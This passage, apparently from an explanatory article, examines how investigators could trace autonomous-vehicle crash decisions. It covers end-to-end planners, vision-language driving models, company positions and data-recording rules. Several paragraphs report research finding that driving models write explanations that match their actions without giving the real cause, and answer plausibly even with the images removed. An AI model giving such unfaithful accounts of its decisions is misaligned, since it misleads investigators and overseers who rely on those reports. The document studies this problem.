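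The public findings so far describe how the cars behaved, which is that they crashed in poor visibility with warnings that seem inadequate. No published account traces one of these crashes from input to decision the way the NTSB did for Tempe. This is partly because the agencies have different roles. The NTSB explains individual accidents in public, while NHTSA looks for defects across a fleet and lets companies request confidentiality for their answers. NHTSA's inquiries also cover every version of FSD, including those from before the 2024 switch, so not every crash is evidence about an end-to-end network.

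Crash statistics matter more when outsiders can't trace a car's individual decisions, but these statistics are in dispute. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter in which it cited a Reuters investigation, accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading safety figures, and criticised gaps in NHTSA's data. These are a politician's claims, but NHTSA evidently lacks some basic numbers, since it asked Tesla for monthly mileage in both of its letters.

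### One network with readable parts

Some researchers have tried to combine joint training with intermediate outputs that people can read. A well-known early example is UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Its parts detect and track road users, map the lanes, forecast movements, predict which areas will be occupied, and plan a path. Hu and colleagues trained the parts together so that training could use errors in the final plan to improve the perception parts too.

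On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, UniAD's planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 1.03 m over three seconds, compared with 2.11 m for ST-P3, an earlier camera-based system. UniAD's path would have hit something in 0.31% of cases, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3.

An investigator could read UniAD's tracked objects and forecasts much like those of a classic pipeline. But its parts pass each other lists of learned numbers, and the system decodes the readable boxes and paths from these separately. The planner can therefore use information that the boxes don't show, as in the leakage found in concept bottleneck models. The occupancy forecast is a partial exception, because a final step explicitly uses it to push the planned path away from areas expected to be occupied.

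*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhiqi Li and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on how much end-to-end planners use their perception. Most of the nuScenes drives go straight ahead, so a model that knows the car's current speed and direction can predict its path for the next three seconds fairly well without any view of the road. When planners received this information, it largely determined the quality of their plans. A system could therefore display a pedestrian accurately and plan a sensible path, even though the plan hardly depended on detecting the pedestrian. Tests in which the planned actions affect what happens next, in a simulator or on a road, are better at exposing this.

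### Driving models that explain themselves

Newer vision-language driving models take in camera images and write a sentence such as "slowing down because the cyclist ahead is moving left" before they output a path. Nvidia trained one such model, Alpamayo-R1 (2025), on driving scenes with written causes, then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that matched the action. Nvidia reported that the reinforcement learning improved the match between reasoning and action by 37%, and that reasoning improved planning accuracy in difficult cases by up to 12% over a version that only output paths.

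A car's written explanation can match its action without giving the real cause. A car that brakes for a stopped lorry while writing that it is braking for a cyclist would score well, because the text and the action agree.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) comes closest to testing whether the written reasoning affects the planned path. It trained vision-language models to write out their reasoning before each plan in simulated driving tasks, then removed one source of information at a time. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly. Removing the data on the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The paper interprets the reasoning as a by-product of training instead of a step towards the plan, which fits earlier evidence of unfaithful reasoning in language models. The researchers trained these models themselves, so the result may not hold for Alpamayo-R1 or commercial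 systems.

Another study, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), asked 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes and degraded or removed the images. The models often still gave plausible answers, using general knowledge and hints in the questions. After a crash, such an explanation could mislead investigators more than no explanation, because it would appear to be based on what the car's cameras recorded.

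In 2024 Wayve, a British company that builds end-to-end driving systems, introduced LINGO-2, a model that drives and comments on its driving. Wayve said it still had work to do to measure how well the model's explanations align with its decisions.

### What the companies say

Each developer defends its own design, partly as marketing. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, says that its system is trained end to end and passes learned representations between its parts, but also produces explicit objects and road features so that separate software can check its plans. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, argues for a "compound" system of several components, partly because it says a network trained on human driving can't reliably tell common but wrong behaviour, such as rolling through a stop sign, from behaviour that is rare but right.

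Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued the opposite in October 2025, saying that information is lost at the boundary between perception and planning. Birds beside a road may be about to cross or settled there, and a label with a position doesn't show which. He also said that Tesla's network can produce readable outputs, including language and three-dimensional maps of occupied space. Wayve says that learning the whole task lets its system adapt to new cities without detailed maps.

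Mobileye argues from correctness and Tesla from performance. Of the four, only Waymo makes checking a central reason for its choice, but it is unclear how far its explicit objects determine the plan, as with UniAD's. The Tempe crash gives some support to Elluswamy's view, because a label destroyed the useful information there.

### What the law requires cars to record

Existing rules mostly require cars to record events. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this record to establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why the car failed to brake. China has had a mandatory standard for data recording in automated vehicles since January 2026.

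California requires autonomous vehicles to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Engineers can replay this data through the software, which makes it useful for an audit. But the rule doesn't require manufacturers to record the objects the software detected, its forecasts or the plans it rejected. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems, but largely leaves vehicles to separate approval rules.

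None of these rules requires an explanation of a decision. In the United States, NHTSA comes closer to getting one by writing to the company afterwards. A company that doesn't answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies can only provide what they recorded or can reconstruct, though. A rule requiring developers to store planned paths and intermediate outputs would help, but for end-to-end systems regulators would also need evidence that those outputs influence the driving.

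### Named objects and unlabelled numbers

The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco are imperfect precedents for LeCun's design. Their logs were readable because the cars' modules passed each other labels such as "bicycle" and "side collision", along with positions in metres, which a JEPA's modules don't do. If Uber's car had used a world model like LeWorldModel, the log for each moment would have contained 192 numbers instead of the object's label and predicted path.

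Investigators could still have seen from the planned actions and their costs that the system predicted no collision. To learn why, they would have needed probes for whether a person was present and how that person was moving. Uber's software kept discarding speed, which is one of the quantities that probes recover least reliably from these models.

However, the labels that made the Tempe crash possible to explain also helped to cause it, because a change from "vehicle" to "other" erased the object's history. A latent state has no such labels, so a world model trained to predict several steps ahead might have tracked the woman's movement across the road without ever settling on what she was.

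Developers could run an ordinary object detector alongside a JEPA and log both. Investigators could then compare the detector's object names and positions with the video. The detector could also trigger the brakes independently, as Volvo's system might have done. But the JEPA planner might have acted on something other than the objects the detector logged. NHTSA already faces this difficulty with the pictures on Tesla's screen.
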